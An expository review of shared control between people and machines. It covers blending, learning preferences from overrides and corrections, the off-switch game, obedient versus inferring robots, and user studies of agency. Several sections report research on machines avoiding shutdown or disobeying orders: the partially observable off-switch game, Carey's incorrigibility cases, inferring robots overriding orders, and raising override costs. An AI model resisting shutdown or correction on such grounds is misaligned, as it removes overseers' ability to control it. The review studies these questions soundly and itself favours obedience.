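# Overriding and Teaching a Machine versus Being Watched by It: Which Gives Better Outcomes in Shared Control

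## What is being compared: watching, overriding and teaching

In shared control, a person and a machine both influence the same actions, either by taking turns or by having their commands blended. Examples include a driver using lane-keeping assistance and an operator steering a robot arm by joystick while software steadies the grip. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) traces the idea to a 1963 proposal for manipulators that would handle radioactive material and turn cranks, guided by an operator's imprecise movements.

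A machine of this kind usually has incomplete information about what the person wants. It can learn more by watching her act for herself, or it can act on her behalf while she keeps the power to stop it, redirect it and teach it. The second approach keeps her in charge and still lets the machine learn, but whether it gives better outcomes depends on what her interventions reveal and how much they burden her.

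### Switching and blending

Under switching, one party at a time has full control. Under blending, the machine combines both commands at every instant. Dragan and Srinivasa write the blend as

(1 − α)U + αP

where U is the user's command, P is the machine's prediction of what she is trying to do, and α is the machine's share, between 0 and 1. At α = 0 she has direct manual control, at α = 1 the machine is autonomous, and switching is the special case in which α jumps between the two. Oh, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Gradient Shared Control*, distinguish a further kind, indirect blending, where the machine solves an optimisation problem instead of averaging. In their own system the robot bends the user's command strongly near an obstacle or a goal and leaves it mostly alone elsewhere.

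Designers usually let α grow with the machine's confidence in its guess about the user's goal. The system in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps α at 0.8 so that the user's command always has some weight. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), the software tracks the operator's gaze and the arm's motion, estimates the probability of each possible goal, and shifts between manual control and full autonomy depending on how uncertain the goal is. By contrast, the system in *SAPS* (2026) blends the operator's commands directly with the final actions of a pretrained robot model, without inferring her intent.

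Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, object that blending requires the operator to supply input at every time step. They prefer to have the machine run alone and the operator step in only when necessary. Stepping in this way is an override, which is a human act that stops or replaces what the machine is doing or about to do. A correction is an override that also shows the machine what to do instead, such as pushing on a robot arm or taking over the steering wheel.

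### From actions to preferences

Researchers represent what the person wants by a reward function, a rule that scores each way of doing the task, with higher scores for better ones. The reward parameter, written θ, is the part of the rule that the person knows but the machine is not given. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) use the example of a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee to a table beside a seated person. The reward adds up features of the motion, such as how upright the mug stays and how close to the table it travels, each multiplied by its weight in θ, and subtracts a penalty that grows with the force the person has to apply.

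To infer θ, the machine starts from a prior, a probability for each candidate value before it has seen anything. When she takes an action a, it multiplies each prior probability by the chance that a person with that θ would have acted so, then rescales the results to sum to one. This is Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ)

The rule needs a model of how people with given preferences behave. The usual one is noisily rational: a person chooses better options more often, without always choosing the best. The probability that she picks option c is

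P(c | θ) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of c under θ and the sum runs over every option c′ open to her. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows her mistakes become rare.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that this one formula covers many kinds of behaviour, provided the designer works out which options the person was choosing among. A person who demonstrates a task chooses one trajectory from all those she could have carried out. A person who switches off a robot chooses between the robot staying where it is and continuing with its plan, so pressing the button is evidence that staying put has the higher reward. However, nobody observes the set of options, and a designer who gets it wrong will draw wrong conclusions from sensible behaviour.

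The best-known application is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell posed it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Later versions allow for noise, but most still assume that the person is only trying to do the task well. The machine is observing passively when the person would have behaved the same way had it not been learning from her.

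Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of making coffee to show two problems with learning by watching. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself, when it should learn that she wants coffee. This is easy to fix. The harder problem is that an efficient routine leaves out things the robot needs to learn. She never opens the cupboard with the backup supplies, because the jar is full, and the robot never sees what to do with a pot that has sat on the hot plate too long. To teach the robot, she would explain the steps and show it the cupboard. She might also let it try, even if the first cup were undrinkable. All of this is slow, and an algorithm that assumes efficient behaviour does not account for it.

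### Four arrangements

These ideas combine into four arrangements, which differ in who acts and in what the machine does with the person's input.

In *watching only*, she does the task and the machine infers θ from what it sees. It uses that inference to act later or elsewhere.

In *override without learning*, the machine acts and she can stop or redirect it, but her intervention doesn't change its estimate of θ. Many robot arms work this way. Losey and colleagues describe impedance control, the most common scheme for physical contact, in which the arm yields like a spring when someone pushes it and returns to its planned path when she lets go. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) notes that the user can correct the robot's current motion this way but not its long-term behaviour. If the robot carries a mug too high above the table, she must hold it down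 the whole way, and do the same the next time it carries the mug.

In *learning from overrides*, the machine treats the same push as evidence about θ. The arm lowers the rest of its path, and because it has learned a preference instead of a path, it also stays low over a second table she never touched. Losey and colleagues compared the two designs using people and a real arm, and found that learning improved task performance and satisfaction. An impedance-controlled arm also yields to a push, so the ability to intervene cannot by itself explain the improvement.

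In *deliberate teaching*, the machine learns from overrides, and the person knows this and also acts or signals to inform it, even if the current task goes somewhat worse as a result.

A system's hardware does not always show which category it belongs to. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, built a robot arm that helps a joystick user reach an object while it infers which object she wants. The user and the robot share control throughout, but the inference assumes that she steers as if she had no assistance, so the system interprets her joystick movements as a passive observer would.

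### What counts as a better outcome

The main measure is regret, the reward lost compared with a machine that knew the person's preferences from the start. Regret differs from accuracy of inference, which is how close the machine's estimate of θ is to the true value. For example, a car that is 73% sure its passenger prefers the slow lane and one that is 99% sure will both take the slow lane. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured regret and two indices of how closely the inferred reward matched the true one. They found relatively little correlation among the three, so a result about accuracy is weak evidence about regret.

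Human effort needs to be listed separately in the comparison. Losey and colleagues measure it as applied force and subtract it from the reward, while Banik and Hovakimyan apply a penalty for each takeover to represent mental load and attention switching. Both penalties are modelling choices, and weighting effort differently can change which arrangement scores better.

User satisfaction can differ from all of these measures. Javdani and colleagues had ten people grasp objects with their system and with a simpler blending method. The new system was faster and needed less joystick input, and users recognised that it was quick. Yet their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (the simpler method) to 7 (the new one). With ten participants, this preference was not statistically significant, but it was contrary to the researchers' prediction. One user complained that the arm seemed to have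 a mind of its own. Dragan and Srinivasa found that preference and speed were correlated across their eight users, but some chose the slower mode on easy tasks because they felt more in control.

### One choice of lane

A small example shows the difference between what the machine learns from an override and what the override does for the person. A car can take a fast lane or a slow one. It initially assigns a probability of 0.6 to the passenger preferring speed and 0.4 to her preferring comfort. Her choices match her preference 80% of the time.

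Suppose that she drives, the car only watches, and she takes the slow lane. A passenger who prefers comfort would do this with probability 0.8, and one who prefers speed with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule gives

P(comfort | slow lane) = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73

Now suppose the car drives. It takes the fast lane, which is the better choice given its prior, and she overrides it and moves it to the slow lane. She could have left it where it was. A passenger who prefers comfort moves the car with probability 0.8, and one who prefers speed moves it by mistake with probability 0.2. These likelihoods are the same as before, so the probability that she prefers comfort is again 0.73.

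Under Bayes' rule, how much an act reveals about a driver's preferences depends on how much more likely the act is under one preference than under another. An override is therefore not inherently more informative than a quiet choice of lane, though it may feel like a stronger statement.

The equal 80% is an assumption, and it can be wrong in either direction. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that β differs between kinds of feedback because some are harder to give. In their study, seven people steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls and also compared pairs of routes. The comparisons were close to optimal, while the demonstrations were noisy enough that fitting β to the data improved the inference. If taking the wheel in time is so hard that only 60% of the passenger's decisions about whether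 to intervene match her preference, the same override raises the probability of comfort from 0.40 to just 0.50. A car that still assumes 80% will be overconfident. Ghosal and colleagues find that overestimating β does much more damage than underestimating it.

When there are more than two options, a stop alone can give a learner much less information than a demonstration. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, gave a simulated learner five pieces of feedback, all of one kind, and measured how many candidate values of θ remained possible. Demonstrations ruled out the most values and emergency stops the fewest. A demonstration implies that the chosen route is better than every alternative, while a stop implies only that halting at that point is better than continuing.

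### Control, coverage and intent

In an active arrangement, the machine acts and a person can intervene. If an override carries no special information, any advantage of this arrangement must come from something else. There are three possible sources, and one can be present without the others.

*Control* is the power to stop a bad action before it does damage. When the car picks the fast lane based on its prior and she cannot intervene, she ends up in the wrong lane 40% of the time. When she can intervene, and her decisions follow her preference 80% of the time, she ends up there 20% of the time. She benefits on the current trip, and no learning is required.

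*Coverage* is data from the situations that the machine itself creates. When a passenger drives herself, the car collects data only from the situations she gets into. If she always moves over early for her exit, it gets no data on what she would want when stuck behind a lorry with 200 metres to go. A car that does the driving may well get into that position, and her response would then provide evidence that the car could not have gathered however long it watched her. Losey's *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* treats such gaps as unavoidable, because a robot will sooner or later meet situations outside its training data. The gaps matter especially for behaviour cloning, which trains a machine to copy recorded demonstrations.

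Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave θ ambiguous if the behaviours possible there never differ in some respect that matters elsewhere. One of their simulations also shows how stops can be useful despite being uninformative on average. In a grid world with pools of lava, stops taught the learner more than comparisons of randomly chosen routes, because the stops clustered where the agent was about to step into lava, while the random pairs seldom differed in lava contact. However, overrides cover only the situations the machine gets into, so a car that never leaves the slow lane collects none about the fast lane.

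*Intent* means that the person chooses her signals in order to inform the machine. This requires her to know that the machine is learning, and it can change what the same action means. Suppose the passenger knows that the car will remember this choice, and takes enough care that 95% of her choices follow her preference. If the car's model allows for her extra care, the same move to the slow lane now raises the probability that she prefers comfort to 0.93 instead of 0.73. Losey argues that people teach better when the robot communicates what it has learned and where it is unsure, because they can then concentrate on the parts it has wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalize the incentive to teach with the assistance game, in which human and machine share the human's reward but only the human knows what it is.

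Overriding a machine and intending to teach it can each happen without the other. Someone who opens the cupboard to show an idle robot where the spare coffee is kept is teaching it without overriding it, while a passenger who grabs the wheel in fright takes control without thinking about what the car will learn.

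## What the power to override is worth, and when it does harm

Of the possible advantages of an active arrangement, only control requires no learning. Its value depends on how often the machine is wrong, how often the person is wrong, and how much effort stepping in takes.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one machine, one person and one proposed action. The action is worth U to the person, and switching the machine off is worth 0. She knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine moves first. It can act at once without consulting her, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for her to permit it or switch the machine off. The machine's goal is to maximise her utility, so their interests don't conflict.

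If she always decides correctly, she permits the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0. Without her, the machine can only pick whichever option is better on average. The value of the override is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from waiting is never negative. Since max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, its average is at least as large as both the average of U and 0. The gain is positive whenever the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, so even a machine that is 99% confident gains a little by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same reasoning as the theorem that free information never hurts a decision-maker, since the human's choice shows the machine whether U is above or below zero.

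Suppose a machine's action is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. If the machine always acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4. If a person can override it without error or effort, she stops every bad action and allows every good one, which raises the expected value to 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. If each override takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.5, the expected value falls to 2.4 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.2, because she overrides 40% of the time.

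All of this value comes from the link between her decision and U. If the switch were tripped at random, the expected value of waiting would be a weighted average of E[U] and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two.

### When she makes mistakes

Now suppose she errs at rate e in both directions: she stops a good action with probability e and lets a bad one through with probability e. The value of the arrangement becomes

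0.6 × 4(1 − e) − 0.4 × 5e − 0.5(0.4 + 0.2e) = 2.2 − 4.5e

where the last term on the left is the cost of her overrides, mistaken ones included. At e = 0.2 the value is 1.3, still well above the 0.4 that the machine earns alone. At e = 0.4 the two are equal, and beyond that she would do better without the switch.

The break-even point of 0.4 is also the probability that the machine's action is bad. This is no accident. Stopping a good action loses 4 and wastes 0.5 of effort, while stopping a bad one saves 5 at a cost of 0.5, so a mistaken override loses exactly as much as a correct one gains. The override therefore pays only while she is wrong less often than the machine. With other payoffs the threshold would shift, but it would still fall as the machine improved:

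| Chance that the action is good | Machine acts alone | Override, no errors | Override, 10% errors | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 2.20 | 1.75 | 40% |
| 80% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 2.65 | 20% |
| 95% | 3.55 | 3.78 | 3.33 | 5% |

Someone who errs 10% of the time is a valuable supervisor for the first machine and a slight liability for the third.

If the machine isn't learning from her, only mistaken overrides can make her power to intervene harmful. Missed overrides, from fatigue or inattention for example, can at most waste it. If she never stops a good action but misses every bad one, the arrangement yields 0.4, exactly what the machine achieves without her.

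A uniform error rate is a simplification, since people are usually more reliable when more is at stake. The noisily rational model captures this: she permits the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)), so her mistakes cluster where U is close to zero and matter least. For a person of this kind, and a machine whose uncertainty about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the value of waiting as

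σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that she permits the action, π′ is the slope of that curve, and a correction is any decision of hers that differs from the machine's own best guess. The first term is the gain from her decisions responding to U. It grows with the machine's uncertainty and is zero when the machine is certain. The second term is the loss her corrections would cause if they were unrelated to U. A machine that is certain therefore has reason to wait for a person only if she never errs.

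"The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

A designer might try to preserve the machine's incentive to wait by keeping it permanently unsure. In simulations this worked, but the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and less as the designer inflated that uncertainty further. The value fell faster when the machine had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off. A machine that is too certain has little reason to let an irrational person switch it off, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use.

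The original game also assumes that she knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that the best joint strategy sometimes has the machine avoid shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational. Suppose the machine's sensors show that an action is worth +4, but she can't see the readings and would sensibly stop it. If the machine waits for her decision, the pair forgoes a payoff of 4. More communication never lowers the pair's expected payoff, but a limited channel can make the machine defer to her less often than it would with no communication.

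*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions that together guarantee that an assistance-game machine stays on only when an attentive person would let it. Two of them are hard to guarantee in practice: the machine must know what the person has observed, and she must never request a shutdown unnecessarily.

### When she misjudges the world

In the off-switch game the person has the better information. Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, in *Multi-View Decision Processes*, study the opposite case, where she and the machine want the same thing but she is wrong about how the world works. A driver might overestimate the danger of the fast lane, for instance. They call the setting an intervention game. It proceeds as follows:

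1. The machine, which has the correct model of the world, commits to a policy, meaning a rule for what it will do in each situation.
2. The person sees the policy and works out her best response according to her own model. She can override any action, at a cost, and does so when she expects to gain more than the override costs her.
3. The machine, which knows her model, has anticipated this response. It chose its policy to give the best real result once she has responded.

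Some invented numbers show how this works. Take a road with three lanes:

| Lane | True value | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 |
| Middle | 8 | 4.5 |
| Slow | 5 | 5 |

Suppose an override lowers the payoff by 1. A naive machine plans as if the driver sees the road the same way it does, so it picks the fast lane. She believes that moving to the slow lane will raise her payoff from 2 to 5 − 1 = 4, so she overrides, and the actual payoff is 4. If she had driven without the machine, she would have taken the slow lane and received 5. A machine that anticipates her response picks the middle lane. She would slightly prefer the slow lane, but not by enough to justify an override, so the pair stay in the middle lane and receive 8.

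If the penalty for an override rises to 4, she expects only 5 − 4 = 1 from moving out of the fast lane, which is less than the 2 she expects from leaving the car alone. She therefore leaves it alone and receives 10. Making it harder for her to intervene has improved the outcome by her own standards, since both players share her reward.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues found the same pattern in two simulations, each 100 steps long. In the first, a car travels along a highway where the faster lanes are riskier, and the simulated driver overestimates the chance of an accident by a factor of up to 50. In the second, the pair must find food on a five-by-five grid while maintaining a shelter that may collapse. The simulated person overestimates how often things go wrong, especially when moving diagonally.

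In both settings, machines that anticipated the person's response did considerably better than the naive machine and than the person's own mistaken control. When the penalty for overriding was small, the naive machine did worst of all, because the person kept overriding it. The pair ended up following her mistaken plan anyway and incurred a penalty for every intervention. As the penalty grew, results moved closer to what two well-informed players would achieve, because she intervened less.

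The highway result is weaker evidence on this last point because the experiment changes the penalty for intervening and the penalty for driving slowly together. The food-and-shelter simulation varies only the penalty for intervening. Neither experiment involved human participants. In the reviews of *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017) published by the machine-learning conference NIPS, one referee called the experiments cursory and another suggested an evaluation on real-world data. The method also assumes that the machine has an exact model of how the person is mistaken, which is a strong assumption when it hasn't yet learned what she wants.

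Making overrides take more effort thus has opposite effects in the two games. When the person knows more than the machine, the added effort only makes the outcome worse, as in the fall from 2.4 to 2.2, but when she knows less, it deters her from interventions that would have done harm. A designer who can't tell which game applies has no basis for making overrides easier or harder, and in practice a driver may know more than the car about her own comfort but less about the chance of a crash.

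### Following orders or inferring what lies behind them

A machine might avoid the damage from mistaken overrides by treating every override as evidence instead of a command. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) ask when this is better than obeying. Their example is a self-driving car that should give up control when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches it to manual by accident.

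In their model, the person orders an action in each round and the robot decides whether to carry it out. She knows θ and is noisily rational, so some of her orders are mistakes. An obedient robot always executes the latest order. An inferring robot uses all her orders so far to estimate θ, then takes the action that is best under that estimate. The autonomy advantage is the extra reward a robot earns compared with executing the order.

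An obedient robot does exactly as well as the person giving it orders, so its autonomy advantage is zero by definition. Milli and colleagues prove that the best inferring robot, which averages over all values of θ in proportion to their probability, never has a negative expected advantage. They also prove that this robot is blindly obedient if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she errs at all, the robot can eventually do better than it would by following her orders. Any one order may be a mistake, but her mistakes do not all err in the same direction, so the robot can learn her preferences more accurately from a long series of orders than from any single one, and can then recognise her mistakes.

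In a simulation of this with ten possible actions per round, described by ten features, the robot's advantage rose towards the maximum possible, while its obedience fell until it followed only optimal orders. A more error-prone person gained more in the end, since the robot had more errors to correct, but the gain took longer because her orders were noisier evidence.

These proofs require the robot to have the right model of the person, and the second half of Milli and colleagues' paper covers what happens when it does not. The robot may, for instance, assume the wrong β. This does not change the actions of a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, the θ under which her orders are most probable, because a wrong β scales the whole estimate and leaves the same action best. A wrong β can mislead the theoretically optimal robot, which weighs her orders against a prior, because β determines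 how much the orders count. The lane-choosing car is vulnerable for the same reason.

Leaving something she cares about out of the robot's model is a more serious error. When the simulated robot lacked some of the relevant features, it disobeyed more than it should have, and its advantage could become negative, meaning she would have been better off with an obedient robot. Adding irrelevant features did far less harm. It made the robot more obedient, because more orders can be sensible under a richer model, and the robot still eventually reached the maximum advantage.

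Assistive robot arms already show a version of this problem. *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes an arm that has a fixed list of tasks. When its user steers towards the fridge, and opening the fridge is not on the list, the arm treats her movement as a mistake and pulls her towards a task that is on the list, however many times she tries. More data can't help, because no value of θ available to the machine describes what she wants. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) states the general result that, in the order-following model, a robot with an incomplete model of preferences continues indefinitely to take suboptimal actions with positive probability.

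The off-switch game has the same weakness. The machine waits for permission because it expects the human's decision to be informative about U. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes that expectation, and with it the machine's reason to follow a shutdown command. Carey argues that obedience to shutdown should depend on less, such as the correctness of one small verified module, rather than that of an entire prior and reward function.

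Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to test whether its model is missing something. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, ten rounds in their simulation. After each order, it checks whether any θ it can represent, fitted to that order alone, would make the order the best choice. With adequate features, the answer should nearly always be yes. If the answer is often no, the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than the plain inferring robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

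The test can only catch omissions that make her orders look senseless. If she gives an order for a reason the robot can't represent, the order may still look sensible for a reason it can represent, and the robot would then pass the test with the wrong idea of what she wants. An obedient machine's losses are no greater than those her own mistakes cause, but a machine that infers what she wants has no such limit unless its model is right. This supports Milli and colleagues' advice to err on the side of obedience for now, at least where her mistakes are not dangerous.

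### How people respond when a machine shares the controls

Real users change how they act once a machine is involved, but the models so far give the person a fixed error rate or a fixed way of choosing. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, asked 24 people to play a computer game in which they steered a fast, twitchy ball with the arrow keys to pop drifting bubbles. Each person played once with direct control, once with an equal blend of their own input and the software's, and once with the software doing all the steering and using their key presses only to guess which bubble they wanted.

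Scores rose with each increase in assistance, and participants changed their strategies. Under the equal blend, 11 of the 24 said they steered towards clusters of bubbles, and several left the fine aiming to the software. When the software did all the steering, ten said they pressed keys more or less at random. The recorded input matched these accounts, with fewer changes of direction as assistance increased. Random key presses are poor evidence of which bubble someone wants. Such changes in strategy are therefore a problem for any system that, like Javdani and colleagues' robot arm, infers a user's goal by assuming she steers as she would without help.

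Aronson and Short then set up a robot arm in a public walkway and invited 30 passers-by to use it to pick up a cup of sweets. The assistance pulled the arm towards points where there was no cup. People still succeeded in 35% of their first four attempts, and everyone succeeded at least once in eight attempts. Those who had struggled then got a larger share of control and a slower arm, and succeeded 95% of the time. Some participants began by moving the joystick just to see how the arm would respond. A machine that infers goals could easily misclassify these movements as attempts to reach something.

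People also test assistance that works well. Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019), in *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control*, had 20 people operate a simulated balancing robot and a simulated race car. The software overrode their commands only when it predicted a fall or a departure from the road, and then changed them as little as it could. With this assistance, people stayed safe more often and for longer. They strongly preferred having it and reported little frustration. However, the researchers saw participants deliberately operate at the edge of safety, and even act against the system to find out how reliable it was. The same people were much more cautious without assistance. A person's error rate measured without assistance may therefore be the wrong one to use once they have it.

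People also want more than performance. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 people guided a robot arm to an object without knowing the machine's share of the command, α, which varied from 0 to 1. As α rose, the arm took shorter paths and people felt less that they were moving it. Across trials, a stronger sense of agency was correlated with a longer path (correlation of 0.52), but some runs with high α had both a near-optimal path and an agency score above neutral.

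The participants then set α themselves with a dial. It averaged close to 0.5 in about 54% of the 192 trials and was near full autonomy in roughly 20%, while only 5% of trials used purely manual control. The dial was set to 0.5 by default, and in two-thirds of trials people did not change it during the trial, so the default may partly explain why the middle setting was so common.

Collier and colleagues also describe an earlier three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries. Full autonomy took significantly less effort, but manual control had the higher average satisfaction score at the end. Jonnavittula and colleagues cite surveys in which disabled adults who operate assistive arms preferred shared autonomy to both full autonomy and full manual control. Together, these findings suggest that people value having some control but don't want to do everything themselves.

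If a person values the feeling of being in charge, that value belongs in the calculation. In the table of payoffs above, someone who errs 10% of the time loses about 0.2 by overseeing a machine that is right 95% of the time. She may reasonably accept that loss if being in charge is worth more than that to her.

The type of help may matter as much as the amount. *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) compared no support with two kinds of assistance. Support that restrained the natural variation in people's movements significantly lowered their sense of agency, while support that acted only on the aspects relevant to the task left it about as high as with no support.

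Predictability matters too. In the user study for *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a navigation system, participants called a rival method "too aggressive" and felt unsafe because they couldn't predict what it would do. Most preferred the new system, which helps little in open space and more when the robot is about to collide or reach its goal. But it also sometimes overrode their commands, which left 2.7% of runs unfinished. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) notes that users tend to reject highly autonomous robots that make more errors.

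*Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people prefer to take over from a robot outright or to blend their control with its own. Participants used a simulated telepresence robot, which carries a camera through a place its user is not in. The robot drove itself through a forest but could not detect pools of toxic waste, so people had to keep it away from them, with a one-second delay on their controls. In one condition, they pressed a button to take over the steering. In the other, they nudged the planned path to one side, and the robot kept to the new path after they let go. In an earlier version, the robot had returned to its own path when users let go, and they had complained of fighting against it.

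Two experiments compared takeover with nudging, each with 20 people, and the second added an animal-spotting task. Workload, exposure to the waste, completion time and sense of control did not differ significantly between the two methods. Eleven of the 20 people preferred takeover in the first experiment and ten in the second. Those who preferred it often mentioned a greater sense of control, while those who preferred nudging found it less effort, especially with the delay. The statistical evidence for no real difference was mostly moderate to strong, so a takeover button does not seem inherently better or worse than continuous nudging, at least in this task.

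Nearly all of these studies lasted a single session, which may put assistance at a disadvantage. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), people controlled two robot arms at once. During the first task, the unassisted group reported less mental and physical workload than either assisted group. The paper's explanation is that shifts in who is in control cause friction until users adapt to them.

*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) studied assistance in the home over a longer period, with muscle signals as the input. By the last day, tasks took less time with shared autonomy than with manual control, workload was comparable, and usability ratings were higher. Manual control sometimes matched shared autonomy on tasks that the user could see clearly and correct by eye. On one trial the robot misdetected an object, which contributed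 to the assisted attempt taking 1.25 minutes longer than the manual one.

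## Inferring preferences from how a person corrects a machine

When a person pushes a robot arm towards the table, the push changes what the arm does next and gives evidence about her preferences, θ, because she could have pushed in another direction or not at all. To use that evidence, the robot has to infer how she would want the rest of the movement to change and what else she could have done. If it gets either wrong, it can infer the wrong preferences from a sensible push.

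### What a push is compared with

Jeon and colleagues call their framework reward-rational choice. It requires the set of options the person chose from and a *grounding function*, which translates each option into robot behaviour. The translation is necessary because the reward scores only what the robot does, not a push or a sentence. The instruction "avoid the rug" translates into all the routes that stay off the rug. A push on the robot's arm translates into the planned path, bent in the direction of the push.

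The options available to a person limit what her correction can reveal. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot crosses a room with a rug in it to reach a goal. A demonstration shows that the person wants the robot to avoid the rug and reach the goal. A correction shows much the same about the rug but nothing about the goal, because every path she could have produced by pushing the robot ends at the goal.

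The options the robot assumes she had also determine how strong a conclusion it can draw. If it assumes she chose among all possible pushes, it infers that hers was close to the best, but if it assumes she only compared the corrected path with the planned one, it infers only that the corrected path is better. The weaker reading is safer when she acts in haste, because knocking the arm sideways to save a vase doesn't show the robot her ideal route.

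The kind of feedback a person chooses can be informative. Someone who presses the stop button has decided not to push the robot's arm, and Jeon and colleagues propose counting that decision as evidence. For instance, she may have stopped the robot because no small push could have fixed its plan.

### From a push to a new estimate of θ

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, worked out how an arm can learn from a push in time to change the rest of the same movement. Their method has five steps:

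1. The robot plans the path with the highest reward under its current estimate of θ and starts to follow it.
2. The person pushes the arm, which yields while the robot measures the force.
3. The robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push. Neighbouring points move together, so the path stays smooth, and the start and end stay where they were. The robot treats the result as the path she wanted.
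4. It adds up each feature along the planned path and along the corrected one, and takes the difference.
5. It uses the difference to update θ, plans a new path and follows that.

The update is

θ ← θ + α[Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)]

where Φ is the list of feature totals along a path and α sets how far one push moves the estimate. If the corrected path stays closer to the table than the planned one, the weight on being close to the table goes up.

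The rule follows from the noisily rational model. Summing over every path she might have wanted would take too long, so Bajcsy and colleagues approximate the probability of the corrected path as

exp(θ·Φ(corrected) − θ·Φ(planned) − λ × distance²)

where the distance is how far she moved the path and λ is the cost of her effort. They also assume that θ is probably near the robot's starting estimate θ₀, with variance α. The most probable θ after one push is then the one that maximises

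θ·[Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)] − |θ − θ₀|² / 2α

The effort term drops out because it doesn't depend on θ. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule, so α reflects the robot's initial uncertainty. The robot keeps only the single best estimate, which makes the calculation fast enough to run during the task but leaves no measure of how uncertain that estimate is.

In simple cases, this shortcut seems to perform only slightly worse than a slower method that tracks a probability for each possible θ. Losey and colleagues compared the two in a simulation of a robot carrying a cup. Normalised regret was 0.62 with the shortcut and 0.55 with the slower method.

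A robot that yields to a push and then returns to its plan is the special case in which α is zero. A robot that keeps the bent path but learns nothing about θ falls between that robot and the learning robot. In another of Losey and colleagues' simulations, the simulated person wanted the arm to stop carrying coffee over a laptop. The learning robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. The path-bending robot needed more corrections and more effort, because each push fixed the path only locally.

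The rule treats the pushes as independent given θ. That is doubtful if she makes one push to complete or undo an earlier one. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* instead interprets connected pushes together. The method also can't learn preferences about speed or timing, since a push only changes the shape of the path.

### The unintended lesson

A push on a jointed arm rarely changes only one feature of its path. Suppose the robot scores a path on two features, closeness to the table and distance from the person, each scaled from 0 to 1, and also has a fixed preference for short paths. Both unknown weights start at zero, and α is 1. The planned path scores 0.2 for closeness to the table and 0.5 for distance from the person.

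She thinks the cup is too high and pushes it down. Because of the angle of her arm, the push also moves the cup away from her, and the corrected path scores 0.6 and 0.7. The update gives

θ = (0, 0) + (0.6 − 0.2, 0.7 − 0.5) = (0.4, 0.2)

She meant to teach the robot only the first number. The second is an accident, but the robot infers from it that she wants it to keep its distance, so it takes a longer route for the rest of the task. She then has to pull it back, which may disturb the height she has just corrected.

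Bajcsy and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2018. The robot treats each push as being about one feature and updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In this example θ becomes (0.4, 0), as she intended. She can still teach the robot about the other feature with a later push.

The remedy works only if the intended change is the largest. If her push had raised closeness to the table by 0.2 and distance from her by 0.3, the robot would have learned only about distance from her, which she changed by accident. The comparison also depends on how the features are scaled, because doubling the scale of one doubles its measured changes.

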